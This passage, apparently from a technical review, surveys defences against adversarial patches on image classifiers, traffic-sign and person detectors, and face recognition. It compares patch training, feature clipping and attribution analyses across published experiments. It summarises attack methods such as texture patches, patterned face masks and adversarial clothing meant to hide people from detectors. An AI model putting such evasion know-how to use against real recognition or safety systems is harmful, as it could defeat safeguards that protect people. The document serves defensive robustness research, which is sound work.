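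Full MAT kept at least 53% accuracy in all four tests. The image-start attack resembles this network's training, in which the stored patches also began as shrunken images. The smooth attack is a better test of unfamiliar patterns, though shrunken photographs contain smooth areas too. Metzen and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack that changes the patch at random and keeps the changes that help. Full MAT kept 57% accuracy under this attack, compared with 27% for universal adversarial training. Its protection is clearly broad, but it could come from a general limit on what any region contributes or from learning to discount a very large variety of patterns.

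Many of the strongest remaining patches against the less robust networks resembled their target class, including one that imitated the skin of a fire salamander. The strongest patches against full MAT didn't resemble anything recognizable, and patches made for the other networks didn't fool it. This suggests that full MAT resists even patches with the texture of a real object, although Metzen and colleagues illustrate this resistance with only one photograph.

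Resistance to such textures would matter because they make very effective patches. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) built a dictionary of 30 synthetic textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attack crops pieces from these textures and pastes them onto an image, using the network's scores to choose the pieces and positions. It doesn't adjust individual pixels or use the network's gradients. The pieces covered 3.1% of the image on average and lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%.

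Yang and colleagues also tried to make ResNet-50 predict a class of their choice. Plain coloured rectangles succeeded on 25.9% of images and covered 18.5% of the area on average. Textured pieces succeeded on 97.6% and covered 7.8%. The textured attack was almost as effective against a network trained to rely on shape instead of texture, and against one trained to resist faint perturbations of the whole image. Yang and colleagues didn't test a patch-trained network, so it is unknown whether MAT would protect against these textures.

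### Patches that look like traffic lights

Metzen and colleagues found that texture had a similar effect on their traffic-light detectors. The detector with universal adversarial training had an average precision of 0.41 on clean images and 0.40 under the noise-start attack, but only 0.29 under the image-start attack and 0.26 against smooth patches. The default version of MAT, with ten stored patches that began as noise, had a worst result of 0.35. When the stored patches began as pieces of real images, the worst result was 0.38.

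Most of the loss came from detecting lights that didn't exist. Without a defence, patches only lowered the average share of real lights that the detector found from 0.47 to 0.37, and after MAT or universal training they barely lowered it. The strongest patch against default MAT looked somewhat like a set of traffic lights, and the false detections often did too. A detector that ignored everything that looked like this would also miss real lights. MAT with image-started patches seems to avoid this problem, since the detector made no false detections in the examples that Metzen and colleagues show.

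### Changing the shape

Wu and colleagues trained networks on rectangles using their method, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), but tested them on stickers and eyeglass frames. The sticker attack places several small rectangles at fixed positions on a stop sign. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network recognized 25% of the signs, and a DOA network trained on 7-by-7-pixel squares recognized 90.5%. The 90.5% is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from 16 versions of DOA, all tested on the same 40 signs. But the other 15 versions scored between 71% and 88.5%, while the best network trained on faint whole-image perturbations scored 42.5%.

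The eyeglass frames differ even more from the training rectangles. They are thin and curved and cover 6.5% of the image, while the rectangles cover about 10%. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that DOA protected against the frames much better than training on faint whole-image perturbations did. They also found that the training rectangle's proportions hardly mattered for this protection, as long as its area stayed about the same and the training search took enough steps.

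These results make it unlikely that the networks only recognize the outline of a rectangle. They are weaker evidence about whether the networks recognize texture, because the attacks on the stickers and the frames both adjust individual pixels by gradient steps, as the training does. The stickers also start from random noise. A network that had learned to discount the fine patterns this kind of search produces could resist both attacks. Relying more on the rest of the image could also help a network resist patches of any shape.

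*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that protection doesn't carry over to every shape. The researchers used DOA to retrain five face-recognition networks on photographs of 100 people. They then attacked the networks with eyeglass frames, stickers on the forehead and cheeks, and patterned face masks. Cloth can't reproduce fine detail, so the mask attack optimizes only a grid of 16 by 8 colours and bends it to fit the face. Before retraining, each attack succeeded on more than 90% of the images when the attacker had full access to the network.

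After the retraining, the masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. VGGFace, the type of network Wu and colleagues had used, was one of the four, even though it kept more than 70% accuracy against the frames and stickers. The masks also hide the mouth and nose, but this probably explains only a small part of their success, because masks made without access to the undefended networks covered the same area and succeeded on only 26% to 30% of images.

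A mask differs from DOA's training rectangles in texture, size, shape and position, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because VGGFace resisted the stickers fairly well even though they cover about 20% of the image, twice the area of the original DOA rectangles. The coarse pattern is a plausible cause, because smooth patches did so much damage to MAT with noise-started patches. To test this, Tong and colleagues would have had to compare coarse and fine patterns on the same mask.

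The fifth network, FaceNet, complicates this explanation. DOA reduced the success rate of masks against FaceNet from 100% to 24%, but protected it much less against frames and stickers. If DOA simply trained every network to discount fine patterns, FaceNet should have resisted frames and stickers better than masks. What a network learns from DOA therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the training patches. Each figure comes from only 100 test photographs, but the difference between FaceNet and the other networks is too large for the small sample to explain.

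### Changing the size

Wu and colleagues also attacked their networks with universal patches of different sizes. The table gives accuracy on faces and traffic signs when the patch covers between 5% and 25% of the image. The DOA network for faces trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image, and the one for signs on squares covering about 5%.

| Network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
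| Faces, undefended | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faces, DOA with 100-by-50 rectangles | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Signs, undefended | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Signs, DOA with 7-by-7 squares | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

On faces, the protection carried over almost completely to patches with one and a half times the training area, then collapsed as patch area rose from 20% to 25%. The network may handle only familiar patch sizes, but a general limit on each region's contribution would also produce a sudden collapse.

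Suppose each of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 feature map has a margin of 1 for the true class. A patch over 10% of the image affects about 5 cells and leaves a margin of 44 outside, so it must add more than 44/5 = 8.8 per cell to change the prediction. A patch over 25% affects about 12 cells and leaves 37, so it needs only a little over 3 per cell. If training has limited the contribution to 5 per cell, the network resists the smaller patch but fails against the larger one. The calculation is only a rough guide because the face network ends in fully connected layers, but it shows why the collapse is weak evidence against a general limit.

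The results near the collapse also vary a lot between versions of DOA. When the patch covered 20% of the image, accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 92.2% across the four versions with 50 search steps. At 10%, it ranged from 96.3% to 97.8%.

The decline on traffic signs is more gradual, even though a 25% patch covers five times the area used in training. A weaker attack may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues optimized the sign patches on 15 images for 5 epochs, and the face patches on 27 images for 20 epochs. The largest sign patches also did less damage to the undefended network.

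Metzen and colleagues also varied the patch size on Tiny ImageNet. MAT, trained on 24-by-24-pixel patches, remained more accurate than the other methods for every size below 40 by 40 pixels. A patch that size would cover about 39% of the image. This result only compares the methods, so MAT may still have been inaccurate against the largest patches.

### Can image-specific training stop universal patches?

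DOA trains only on image-specific patches, so its success in the size tests also suggests that such training can protect against universal patches. Rao and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. Under universal patches aimed at one target class, their undefended network had an error rate of 74.8%. The network trained with full location optimization had an error rate of only 9.1%, compared with 8.8% on clean images. But in experiments by Metzen and colleagues, a network trained on image-specific patches had only 6% accuracy under the strongest universal attack.

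The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. The table shows Wu and colleagues' result for faces, with a patch that covers 10% of the image.

| | Rao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Metzen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Patch area in training | 6.25% | About 10% | About 14% |
| Position in training | Optimized, outside the centre | Worst position for a grey rectangle | Random, may cover the object |
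| Search steps in training | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| Universal attack | One target class, same position on every image | 27 images, 20 epochs, random positions | 2,500 steps, many settings, random positions |
| Accuracy without defence | 25.2% | 41.2% | 2% |
| Accuracy after training | 90.9% | 97.8% | 6% |

Metzen and colleagues set a harder task, with larger patches that could cover the object and 200 classes to distinguish. But these differences can't be the whole explanation, because MAT reached 53% in the same setting.

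The training search is a more likely reason. For image-specific training, Metzen and colleagues drew each step size at random from the same range as for MAT, with a median of about 0.003. Five steps could therefore move each colour value by less than 2% of its full range in half of the training patches, and by 10% or more in fewer than a quarter. Most of the training patches were still close to random colours, and random colours gave almost no protection in Rao and colleagues' occlusion training on CIFAR-10. MAT can use the same step sizes because small changes add up in its stored patches, whereas image-specific training discards those changes.

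Larger steps alone were not enough. Shared adversarial training used steps large enough to reach any colour within five updates, and it also reached only 6%. But its search had to find one patch that fooled the network on 128 images at once, which is hard to do in five updates.

The strength of the test attack probably matters as well. Metzen and colleagues tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum for each kind of attack and reported the lowest accuracy. Only a few combinations of the noise-start attack greatly reduced the accuracy of networks given image-specific or shared training, and these networks would have looked quite robust under most of the others. Rao and colleagues give results for one target class as an example and don't report how many steps the attack took. A wider search might therefore have found universal patches that caused an error well above 9.1%.

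Even so, a stronger universal attack is unlikely to erase all of the protection, because a universal patch can't do more damage than the best image-specific patches in the same positions. Rao and colleagues' strongest image-specific attack caused 45.1% error on this network. Unless that attack missed a great many errors, the error from universal patches outside the centre should stay well below the undefended network's 74.8%.

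Rao and colleagues also cite *Universal Adversarial Training* as evidence that image-specific training protects against universal attacks. That paper studied faint perturbations of the whole image, for which the claim is better supported. When Metzen and colleagues tested such perturbations, image-specific training raised accuracy under the strongest universal attack from 3% to 21%, while MAT reached 39%. Image-specific training may help more here than against patches because each colour value could change only slightly, so five short steps covered more of the allowed range.

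The evidence suggests that image-specific training can protect against universal patches, but only if the search during training produces patches strong enough for the network to learn from. To settle how much protection it gives, researchers would need to run Metzen and colleagues' full set of attacks on networks trained with Rao and colleagues' method.

### From patches to clothing

The largest change in both size and texture comes from work on object detectors, where an adversarial clothing texture covers most of a person's body and is meant to stop the detector from finding them. Li and colleagues tested two such attacks in 2025. AdvTexture repeats an optimized pattern across the clothing so that it works from many angles, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage. Both leave little of the person uncovered, so relying on the uncovered parts helps less than it does against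 a small patch.

The training method PBCAT combines local patches with faint noise over the whole image. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch, which is a square placed at random within the object's bounding box, usually near the centre. If the box is square, the patch covers 16% of it. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares, calculates the average size of the loss gradient in each and keeps the half with the largest values.

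Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 64 inside the selected squares and by up to 4 elsewhere. The training patches are therefore more restricted than ordinary adversarial patches, which can replace the part of the image they cover with any colours. Li and colleagues added the whole-image noise because clothing can put adversarial patterns almost anywhere on a person, and they expected that training on small patches alone would prepare a model poorly for that.

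Li and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their method. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The patch attack and the clothing attacks used different sets of images. The row for noise alone comes from an earlier detector whose training recipe they largely followed.

| Training | Patch attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
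| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected squares and noise (full PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The detector trained only on square patches had almost no protection against adversarial clothing, but it also did slightly worse than the undefended detector against patches. Its failure on clothing is therefore weak evidence about whether effective patch training would transfer, though Li and colleagues took it as a sign that patch training doesn't generalize to larger attacks. Possible reasons for the failure are the limited colour range of the training patches and PBCAT's shortcut of updating the detector after every change to the patch, which reduces the computation needed for training.

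Compared with training on noise alone, adding square patches raised the detector's precision against patches from 56.1 to 72.8 but lowered it against both kinds of clothing, from 39.6 to 19.5 for AdvCaT. This would be expected if the detector had learned something specific to square patches. The comparison needs some caution because the noise-only detector was trained separately.

Keeping only the most sensitive squares reversed the loss. With full PBCAT, precision rose to 60.2 against AdvTexture and 56.4 against AdvCaT. (Elsewhere in the paper, the first figure is 63.3 instead of 60.2, apparently for the same setup.) When Li and colleagues chose the squares at random, precision against AdvTexture was only 14.2, so breaking up the patch was not enough by itself.

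Larger training patches didn't help against clothing either. Li and colleagues doubled the width of a 16-square patch, so that it spanned 64% of a square box before they discarded half of the squares. Precision against AdvTexture fell from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that patches this large destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from what remains. If so, training on bigger patches won't by itself prepare a network for bigger attacks.

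PBCAT also resisted two kinds of unfamiliar patch designed by other researchers, including one meant to look natural. Precision rose from 31.7 to 90.9 against one and from 54.4 to 86.3 against the other. However, Li and colleagues optimized these patches on the undefended detector, so the results don't show whether PBCAT would resist an attacker who adapts to the defence.

As with DOA on faces, the protection depended on the network. With PBCAT training, FCOS, another convolutional detector, scored 55.1 against AdvTexture but only 26.0 against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT.

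## What measurements of individual regions show

Measuring individual regions could show whether patch training makes the network give more weight to the rest of the image or less to the patch, which accuracy alone can't show. A deletion test checks whether the prediction depends on the regions that an attribution map highlights. Feature norms show how strongly the network responds at the patch, and a location map shows where in the image patch attacks succeed.

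Researchers have almost never compared these measurements in networks with and without patch training, which they would need to do to explain its effects. The only published comparison of attribution maps before and after patch training seems to cover a single photograph, and there seems to be no such comparison of feature norms. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect.

### How many regions carry the prediction

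Let $s_i$ be the share of the predicted class's score that comes from cell $i$ of the last feature map, counting negative contributions as zero. The effective number of regions is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If all 49 cells of a 7 by 7 map contribute equally, each share is 1/49 and the effective number is 49. If one cell contributes half of the total and the other 48 split the rest equally, the squared shares add up to about 0.255 and the effective number is 1/0.255, or about 3.9. Doubling all the class scores doubles the raw contributions but doesn't change the shares or the effective number.

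If patch training makes a network draw on more of the scene, the effective number should rise on clean images. But an even spread doesn't ensure robustness. Suppose two networks each have a total margin of 49 on a clean image. The first spreads it evenly over 49 cells, so its effective number is 49. A four-cell patch leaves a margin of 45 outside it, and if the patch can add 15 per cell against the prediction, it adds 60 and changes the prediction. The second network has half of its margin in one cell, so its effective number is 3.9. A four-cell patch over that cell leaves about 23, but if this network limits the patch to 5 per cell, the patch adds just 20 and the prediction survives.

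Capping contributions can also raise the effective number. Reducing the contribution of the second network's strongest cell from 24.5 to 5 raises the effective number from 3.9 to about 23, although the other cells contribute no more than before. A useful study would therefore report the margin outside the patch and the amount the patch adds, as well as the shares.

### Attribution maps before and after patch training

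Grad-CAM is a common way to draw attribution maps for CNNs. It weights each channel of a feature map by the gradient of a class score with respect to that channel, averaged over all locations. It then sums the weighted channels at each location and sets negative totals to zero. If a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM on the last feature map gives each region's positive contribution to the class score, up to a constant factor. For other networks, it only approximates these contributions.

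Gittings and colleagues used Grad-CAM on VGG-19, which ends in fully connected layers, before and after training it with Vax-a-Net. Their example is the shark photograph with a "wallaby" patch. Without the patch, both networks' maps for "shark" highlighted the area containing the shark, so the defended network showed no obvious sign of using more of the scene.

On the patched photograph, the undefended network's map for "shark" still highlighted the uncovered part of the shark. The network still had evidence for the right answer, but the patch outweighed it. After training, the patch no longer stood out in the maps for either class. A smaller contribution from the patch explains this better than wider use of the scene does, but the maps can't show whether the network limits the influence of all regions or only discounts familiar patterns. Gittings and colleagues also scaled each map separately,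 so the evidence for "shark" could have grown everywhere without changing the map.

A patch may influence the prediction even if a map doesn't highlight it. *IAP* (2025) studied patches designed to be hard to see and reports that Grad-CAM's highest point lay outside the patch on 53.7% of the attacked images for ResNet-50, and on more than 70% for the other architectures. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) optimized patches to stay out of Grad-CAM maps while still fooling the network. Those patches were also much less visible in maps made by sliding a small black box over the image and recording how the score changed.

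### Deleting the most important pixels

A deletion test removes the regions with the highest attribution and checks whether the prediction changes. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on an undefended Inception-v3 with ImageNet photographs in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up a pixel's gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. They then blacked out the pixels with the highest attributions.

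Blacking out the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of about a third of the clean images. Among images misclassified because of a patch, the same deletion changed the label of 99.7% of those with a banana patch, 98.1% of those with a toaster patch and 99.2% of those with a baseball patch. The banana and toaster patches covered a quarter of the image, so the deletion removed at most 1.6% of the patch's area. In the examples that Jha and colleagues show, most of the deleted pixels were inside the patch.

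Deleting high-attribution pixels also changed 71% to 97% of the labels on images with faint whole-image perturbations, so the patch result does not establish that a few pixels in the patch determine the whole prediction. Adversarial predictions may be so fragile that many small changes would undo them. Deleting randomly chosen pixels from the patch would help show whether the high-attribution pixels matter more than others.

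If a network kept the same label through more deletions in this test after patch training, it might be using more of the scene, or it might only have adapted to images with covered regions. A network's output can also depend on the mask itself. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) compared several masking values on three CNNs and found that none was consistently best for a given network or dataset. A fair comparison would therefore need several kinds of mask and an occlusion-trained network as a control.

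### Where patches succeed

Rao and colleagues made only one regional measurement on their patch-trained networks, which was to map patch locations. They ran their attack with full location optimization 1,000 times, apparently on one image, and recorded where the patches ended up. Patches fooled the undefended and occlusion-trained networks almost everywhere outside the protected centre. None of the 1,000 attempts fooled the network trained with full location optimization, and patches fooled the other patch-trained networks only in specific places.

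These maps have serious limits. Each attempt made only 10 colour updates, compared with 25 during training, so a longer search might succeed in places that look safe. The maps also count where patches end up, which depends partly on where the greedy search tends to move them, so a place with many successful patches may be easy for the search to reach rather than especially vulnerable. They also don't directly show which parts of the clean image the network uses.

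Under the survival condition, a patch that can add enough for a rival class succeeds wherever it is placed. If training reduces the amount a patch can add or raises the image's total margin, only patches that cover a lot of the evidence succeed. The smaller vulnerable area in Rao and colleagues' maps is consistent with either change. If the evidence were spread evenly and a patch could add the same amount anywhere, it would succeed everywhere or nowhere. The remaining weak spots suggest that the evidence is still uneven, or that patches can add more in some places than in others.

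PatchMap, the benchmark by Kimhi and colleagues, tests locations more thoroughly. It places the same finished patch at every position on a grid and records the predicted class and confidence each time, so the map doesn't depend on the path of a search. The first version contains over 100 million predictions from a standard ResNet-50, enough for roughly 10,000 complete maps. Covering every combination of image, patch and size would require 1.5 million.

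Kimhi and colleagues found that a patch generally lowered the classifier's confidence more where a segmentation network was more certain that an object was present. The match was far from perfect, and in their examples much of the object was not among the most vulnerable places. The evidence the classifier uses therefore seems to be spread unevenly within objects, as well as between object and background.

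The full maps don't include any robustly trained network. A separate comparison of placement rules includes a ResNet-50 trained on faint whole-image perturbations, but no patch-trained network. With 50-by-50-pixel patches, placing the patch over the object instead of at random raised the success rate by 3 to 6 percentage points for the robust network and 4 to 7 points for the standard one, so position mattered about as much for both. But the patches were ready-made, and a patch optimized for the robust network might depend on position differently.

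Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, avoided this problem by optimizing a new patch at every position. Each patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. They ran a 100-step search at each of 196 positions on a regular grid and 169 positions between them. They compared standard networks, including ResNet-50, with versions trained on faint whole-image perturbations. In the robust networks, attacks were strongest over features specific to the object's class, so the map of attack strength looked like "a sort of saliency map". The standard networks' maps did not show this pattern.

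This is what the survival condition predicts if training reduces what a patch can add. In a standard network, even a tiny patch can add so much that it hardly matters what it covers. Once the patch adds less, it must also cover evidence for the true class to change the prediction. The whole-image training did give some protection, raising ResNet-50's accuracy under Croce and Hein's strongest patch attack from 1.2% to 14.5%. However, a larger total margin could produce the same pattern, and the maps come from a few example images. Repeating the experiment with a patch-trained ResNet would be one of the best ways to test whether patch training has the same effect, especially if the experiment also recorded the region contributions.

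### Limiting features directly

Yu and colleagues tested how much protection their clipping layers, which limit the length of each feature vector, provide without patch training. They inserted the layers throughout networks already trained on ImageNet. The only further step was a pass over the training data to readjust the networks' normalization statistics.

Limiting vectors to 1.1 times the mean length ($\alpha = 1.1$) raised ResNet-50's accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack from 0.3% to 59.6%, for patches covering 5% of the image. Inception-v3's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 59.6%, and MobileNet-V2's from 4.7% to 49.5%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points because clipping also shortens some vectors that carry evidence for the true class. The attack optimized its patches on the clipped networks, so the defence doesn't rely on the attacker being unaware of it.

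The clipping layer doesn't recognize patterns, and its protection carried over well to other patches. Accuracy stayed between 55.7% and 63.3% for four target classes and fell only from 58.3% to 55.4% when the patch was four times as wide as it was high. It was 50.6% against patches optimized for a single image, a case that Yu and colleagues' derivation of the large feature norms doesn't cover. Limiting each region can therefore provide a lot of protection without training the network on patches.

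One reason to clip at many layers is that a patch also raises the mean vector length, which sets the clipping limit. Suppose 45 clean cells have vectors of length 1 and four patched cells have vectors of length 10. The mean is then 1.73, and clipping with $\alpha = 1.1$ reduces the patched vectors to about 1.9 each, for a total of 7.6 instead of 40. If the patched vectors instead have length 100, the mean rises to about 9.1, and they total about 40 even after clipping. Clipping at earlier layers makes such extreme vectors harder to produce. In Yu and colleagues' tests, using too few clipping layers lowered accuracy under attack.

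Clipping also fails when the object provides little evidence. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an image of chocolate sauce had so little distinctive texture that its feature vectors were short, and the patch's vectors outweighed them even after clipping.

The most useful result for understanding patch training comes from combining it with clipping. Yu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, using Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) for patch training and $\alpha = 1.2$ for clipping. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under Brown and colleagues' attack.

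| Defence | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% |
| DOA | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| Clipping | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| Both | 91.9% | 68.0% |

Clipping raised the DOA network's accuracy under attack by another 21 points, so DOA probably hadn't already given the network an equally tight limit. DOA also added 13 points to the accuracy under attack that clipping achieved alone, so it must have changed something that clipping didn't. It may have raised the margin outside the patch or turned the patch's feature vectors away from the rival classes, which would reduce the vectors' contribution without shortening them. Yu and colleagues didn't measure feature norms in the DOA network, so we can't tell whether DOA also shortened the vectors.

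### What whole-image training changes

Researchers have studied networks trained on faint whole-image perturbations in much more detail. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared 18-layer ResNets trained this way with standard ones. They mapped how sensitive the prediction was to each pixel, averaging over noisy copies of the image. After adversarial training, the maps were sparser and followed the outlines of objects.

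Zhang and Zhu also repainted test images in other styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network recognized 7% of the images it had classified correctly before, while the adversarially trained networks recognized 15% to 21%. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so they also tested a network they had deliberately undertrained on clean images. It also recognized 7%, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

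Recognizing a shape usually requires combining information from a larger area than recognizing a texture does. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) combined crops from six images, none of which the network assigned to a chosen class. A standard ResNet-50 often assigned the combined image to that class, with an average probability of 0.62. The average was 0.19 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so local pieces alone had less effect on its classification.

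In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how sparse the attributions were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal attribution and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, whole-image adversarial training raised the average index by 0.08 and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Penalizing large weights during ordinary training raised the index by 0.02.

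If patch training also made attributions sparser, the network could still be using more of the scene, because sparse pixels aren't necessarily concentrated in a few regions. The outline of a dog takes up a small share of the pixels but can cross many of the 49 cells, so the effective number of regions could rise.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect patch training to have a different effect. Chalasani and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of weights $w_i$, a label $y$ of either 1 or −1, and an attacker who can change every pixel $x_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst-case loss is

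$$g\Big(\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| - y\sum_i w_i x_i\Big),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. The attacker benefits from every weight, so training pushes the weights of weakly informative pixels towards zero. For a patch in region $P$, with pixel values between −1 and 1, the same calculation gives

$$\max_P\; g\Big(\sum_{i\in P}|w_i| - y\sum_{i\notin P} w_i x_i\Big).$$

The attacker now benefits only from the weights inside one region. Training can reduce the loss by moving weight from the most damaging region to others, which favours spreading the evidence over making it sparse. However, a single layer of weights can't learn to cap contributions, so this calculation leaves out one of the main ways a deep network could resist the attack.

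Research on feature vectors also suggests how training might limit a patch's effect. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that attacks on undefended networks produced feature vectors unlike those of ordinary images. Adversarial training made the two sets of vectors much more similar, which suggests that attacks that still succeed turn one ordinary kind of feature into another. If patch training has the same effect, the extreme vectors at the patch should disappear. Results from faint, whole-image perturbations can't establish this, because these perturbations can't change any one region as much as a patch can, and they also alter regions that a patch leaves alone.

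### When wider context is the weakness

Drawing on more of the scene can also make a network easier to attack. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attacked the detector YOLOv2 with a patch in the top-left corner that covered less than 6% of the image. The patch never overlapped the objects it was meant to hide, but it lowered the detector's average precision from 76.9 to 56.2 out of 100. In a related test, white patches and patches of random noise did not have this effect, so the optimized content was responsible.

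YOLOv2 predicts objects separately in each cell of a grid, but the features in each cell depend on a large part of the image. Saha and colleagues therefore trained the detector to rely less on what lies outside an object's bounding box. Their penalty uses the same kind of gradients as Grad-CAM. For each detection, they calculated how sensitive the score was to every location of an intermediate feature map and scaled these sensitivities $\hat\beta_{ij}$ to add up to 1. They then added the loss

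$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} \hat\beta_{ij},$$

which is lowest when all of the sensitivity lies inside the box. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) also builds attributions into training, but to protect classifiers against imperceptible changes.

The table compares this penalty with other defences against universal patches.

| Detector | Clean precision | Precision under attack |
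|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Patch training, 30 search steps | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Patch training, 2,000 search steps | 64.0 | 41.6 |
| Training with objects pasted out of context | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Smaller filters in the last layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.1 | 64.8 |

The penalty cut the loss from the attack almost in half with little effect on clean precision. Maps from a version of Grad-CAM adapted to detectors also showed less use of context after the training, although Saha and colleagues show only a few examples. Patch training gave no protection, but this is weak evidence against it because the version with 2,000 search steps still had low clean precision after almost six days and was probably far from fully trained.

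These results seem to conflict with the idea that using more of the scene protects a network, because a network can use more of it in two ways. If more cells of a classifier's last feature map contribute evidence, the margin outside the patch can grow. If each cell draws on a larger area of the image, a patch can affect more cells, including those at the object. The second effect is clearest in the detector with smaller filters, which the corner patch no longer affected. That detector lost 17 points of clean precision because its cells had less context.

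Context can also help expose an attack. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) checks whether the detected objects fit together and whether neighbouring regions of the same object give consistent predictions. It was generally better at detecting attacks in scenes with more objects, because they provided more context to check a false object against.

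## How much robustness survives stronger attacks

The measured accuracy of a patch-trained network depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. The same network can look almost as accurate on patched images as on clean ones under a weak search, yet misclassify most patched images under a stronger one, even with the same patch size and kind of search. Rao and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by running their random-place attack with more gradient steps and more attempts per image.

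### More steps and more attempts

The table shows the robust test error of their undefended network and three trained ones. The attacks made three attempts per image, except in the last column, where they made 30.

| Patches in training | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
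| Random colours, random places | 54.7% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Optimized, always in the corner | 31.2% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 63.8% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| Optimized, random places | 16.4% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

The error of the network trained with randomly placed patches hardly changes between 10 and 100 attack steps, staying within nine points of the 9.1% error on clean images. It then triples by 1,000 steps. Nearly half of the predictions that survive the 100-step attack fail under the 1,000-step attack. The error rises by 19 points between 500 and 1,000 steps, so a longer search would probably find even more harmful patches.

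Three attempts of 1,000 steps and 30 attempts of 100 steps both take 3,000 steps per image. Against this network, the long attempts caused 57.2% error and the short ones 33.0%, so a 100-step search seems to fail to find many of the harmful patches, wherever it starts. Against the network trained on random colours, however, the 30 short attempts caused slightly more error than the long ones.

The network trained on patches from 25-step searches, and its error stays nearly flat for searches of up to 100 steps. It may therefore have learned partly to make harmful patches harder to find. But about 43% of its predictions survived the 1,000-step attack, compared with none of the undefended network's, so it must have learned something else too, unless far longer searches would also defeat those predictions.

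### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

When an attack fails, a harmful patch may still exist that the search didn't find, so the measured error is a lower limit on the error that the best possible attack would cause.

Repeated attempts raise this limit because each starts from different colours and a different place. If every attempt has an independent chance $q$ of fooling the network on some image, the chance that at least one of $r$ attempts succeeds is

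$$1-(1-q)^r .$$

If each attempt has a $q = 5\%$ chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 14% of the time, and at least one of 30 succeeds 79% of the time. Averaging over the attempts would give 5% in both cases. Rao and colleagues count the worst case, which is the right measure when the attacker has a copy of the network, because the attacker can then run many searches in private and use only the best patch.

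Weak attacks can also hide differences between defences, such as the benefit of full location optimization during training. With 50 steps, three attempts and full location search, the error was 25.7% for the network trained with patches at random locations, 26.0% after training with random location optimization, and 24.4% after training with full location optimization. Under the strongest version of the same attack, the errors were 63.3%, 62.8% and 45.1% respectively.

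Robustness claims failed most dramatically when they relied on attacks that ignored part of the defence. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested two early defences, one that smooths suspicious pixels and one that removes the patch before classification. Against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, the smoothing defence kept 78% accuracy when the attacker ignored the smoothing, but only 14% when the attacker optimized through it. The accuracy of the patch-removal defence fell from 56% to 13%. Patches in the corners of the image were enough to cause these drops. Because removing the patch gives no useful gradient, they computed the attack's gradients as if that step left the image unchanged.

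Patch training adds no such step. The defended network is an ordinary CNN with different weights, so a gradient attack on it already accounts for the whole defence. Attacks can then differ only in how well they search for an effective patch.

### The worst case on photographs and traffic signs

In their main results, Rao and colleagues combined three attempts of 1,000 steps each with 30 attempts of 100 steps each. For the network trained with patches at random places, the random-place attack caused 60.9% error, less than four percentage points more than the three long attempts caused alone.

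Adding location search to the attack raised the error only to 63.3%. In the weaker setting of 50 steps and three attempts, the same change had raised it from 16.8% to 25.7%. Location search probably adds less to the stronger attack because 33 random starting places already cover much of the border.

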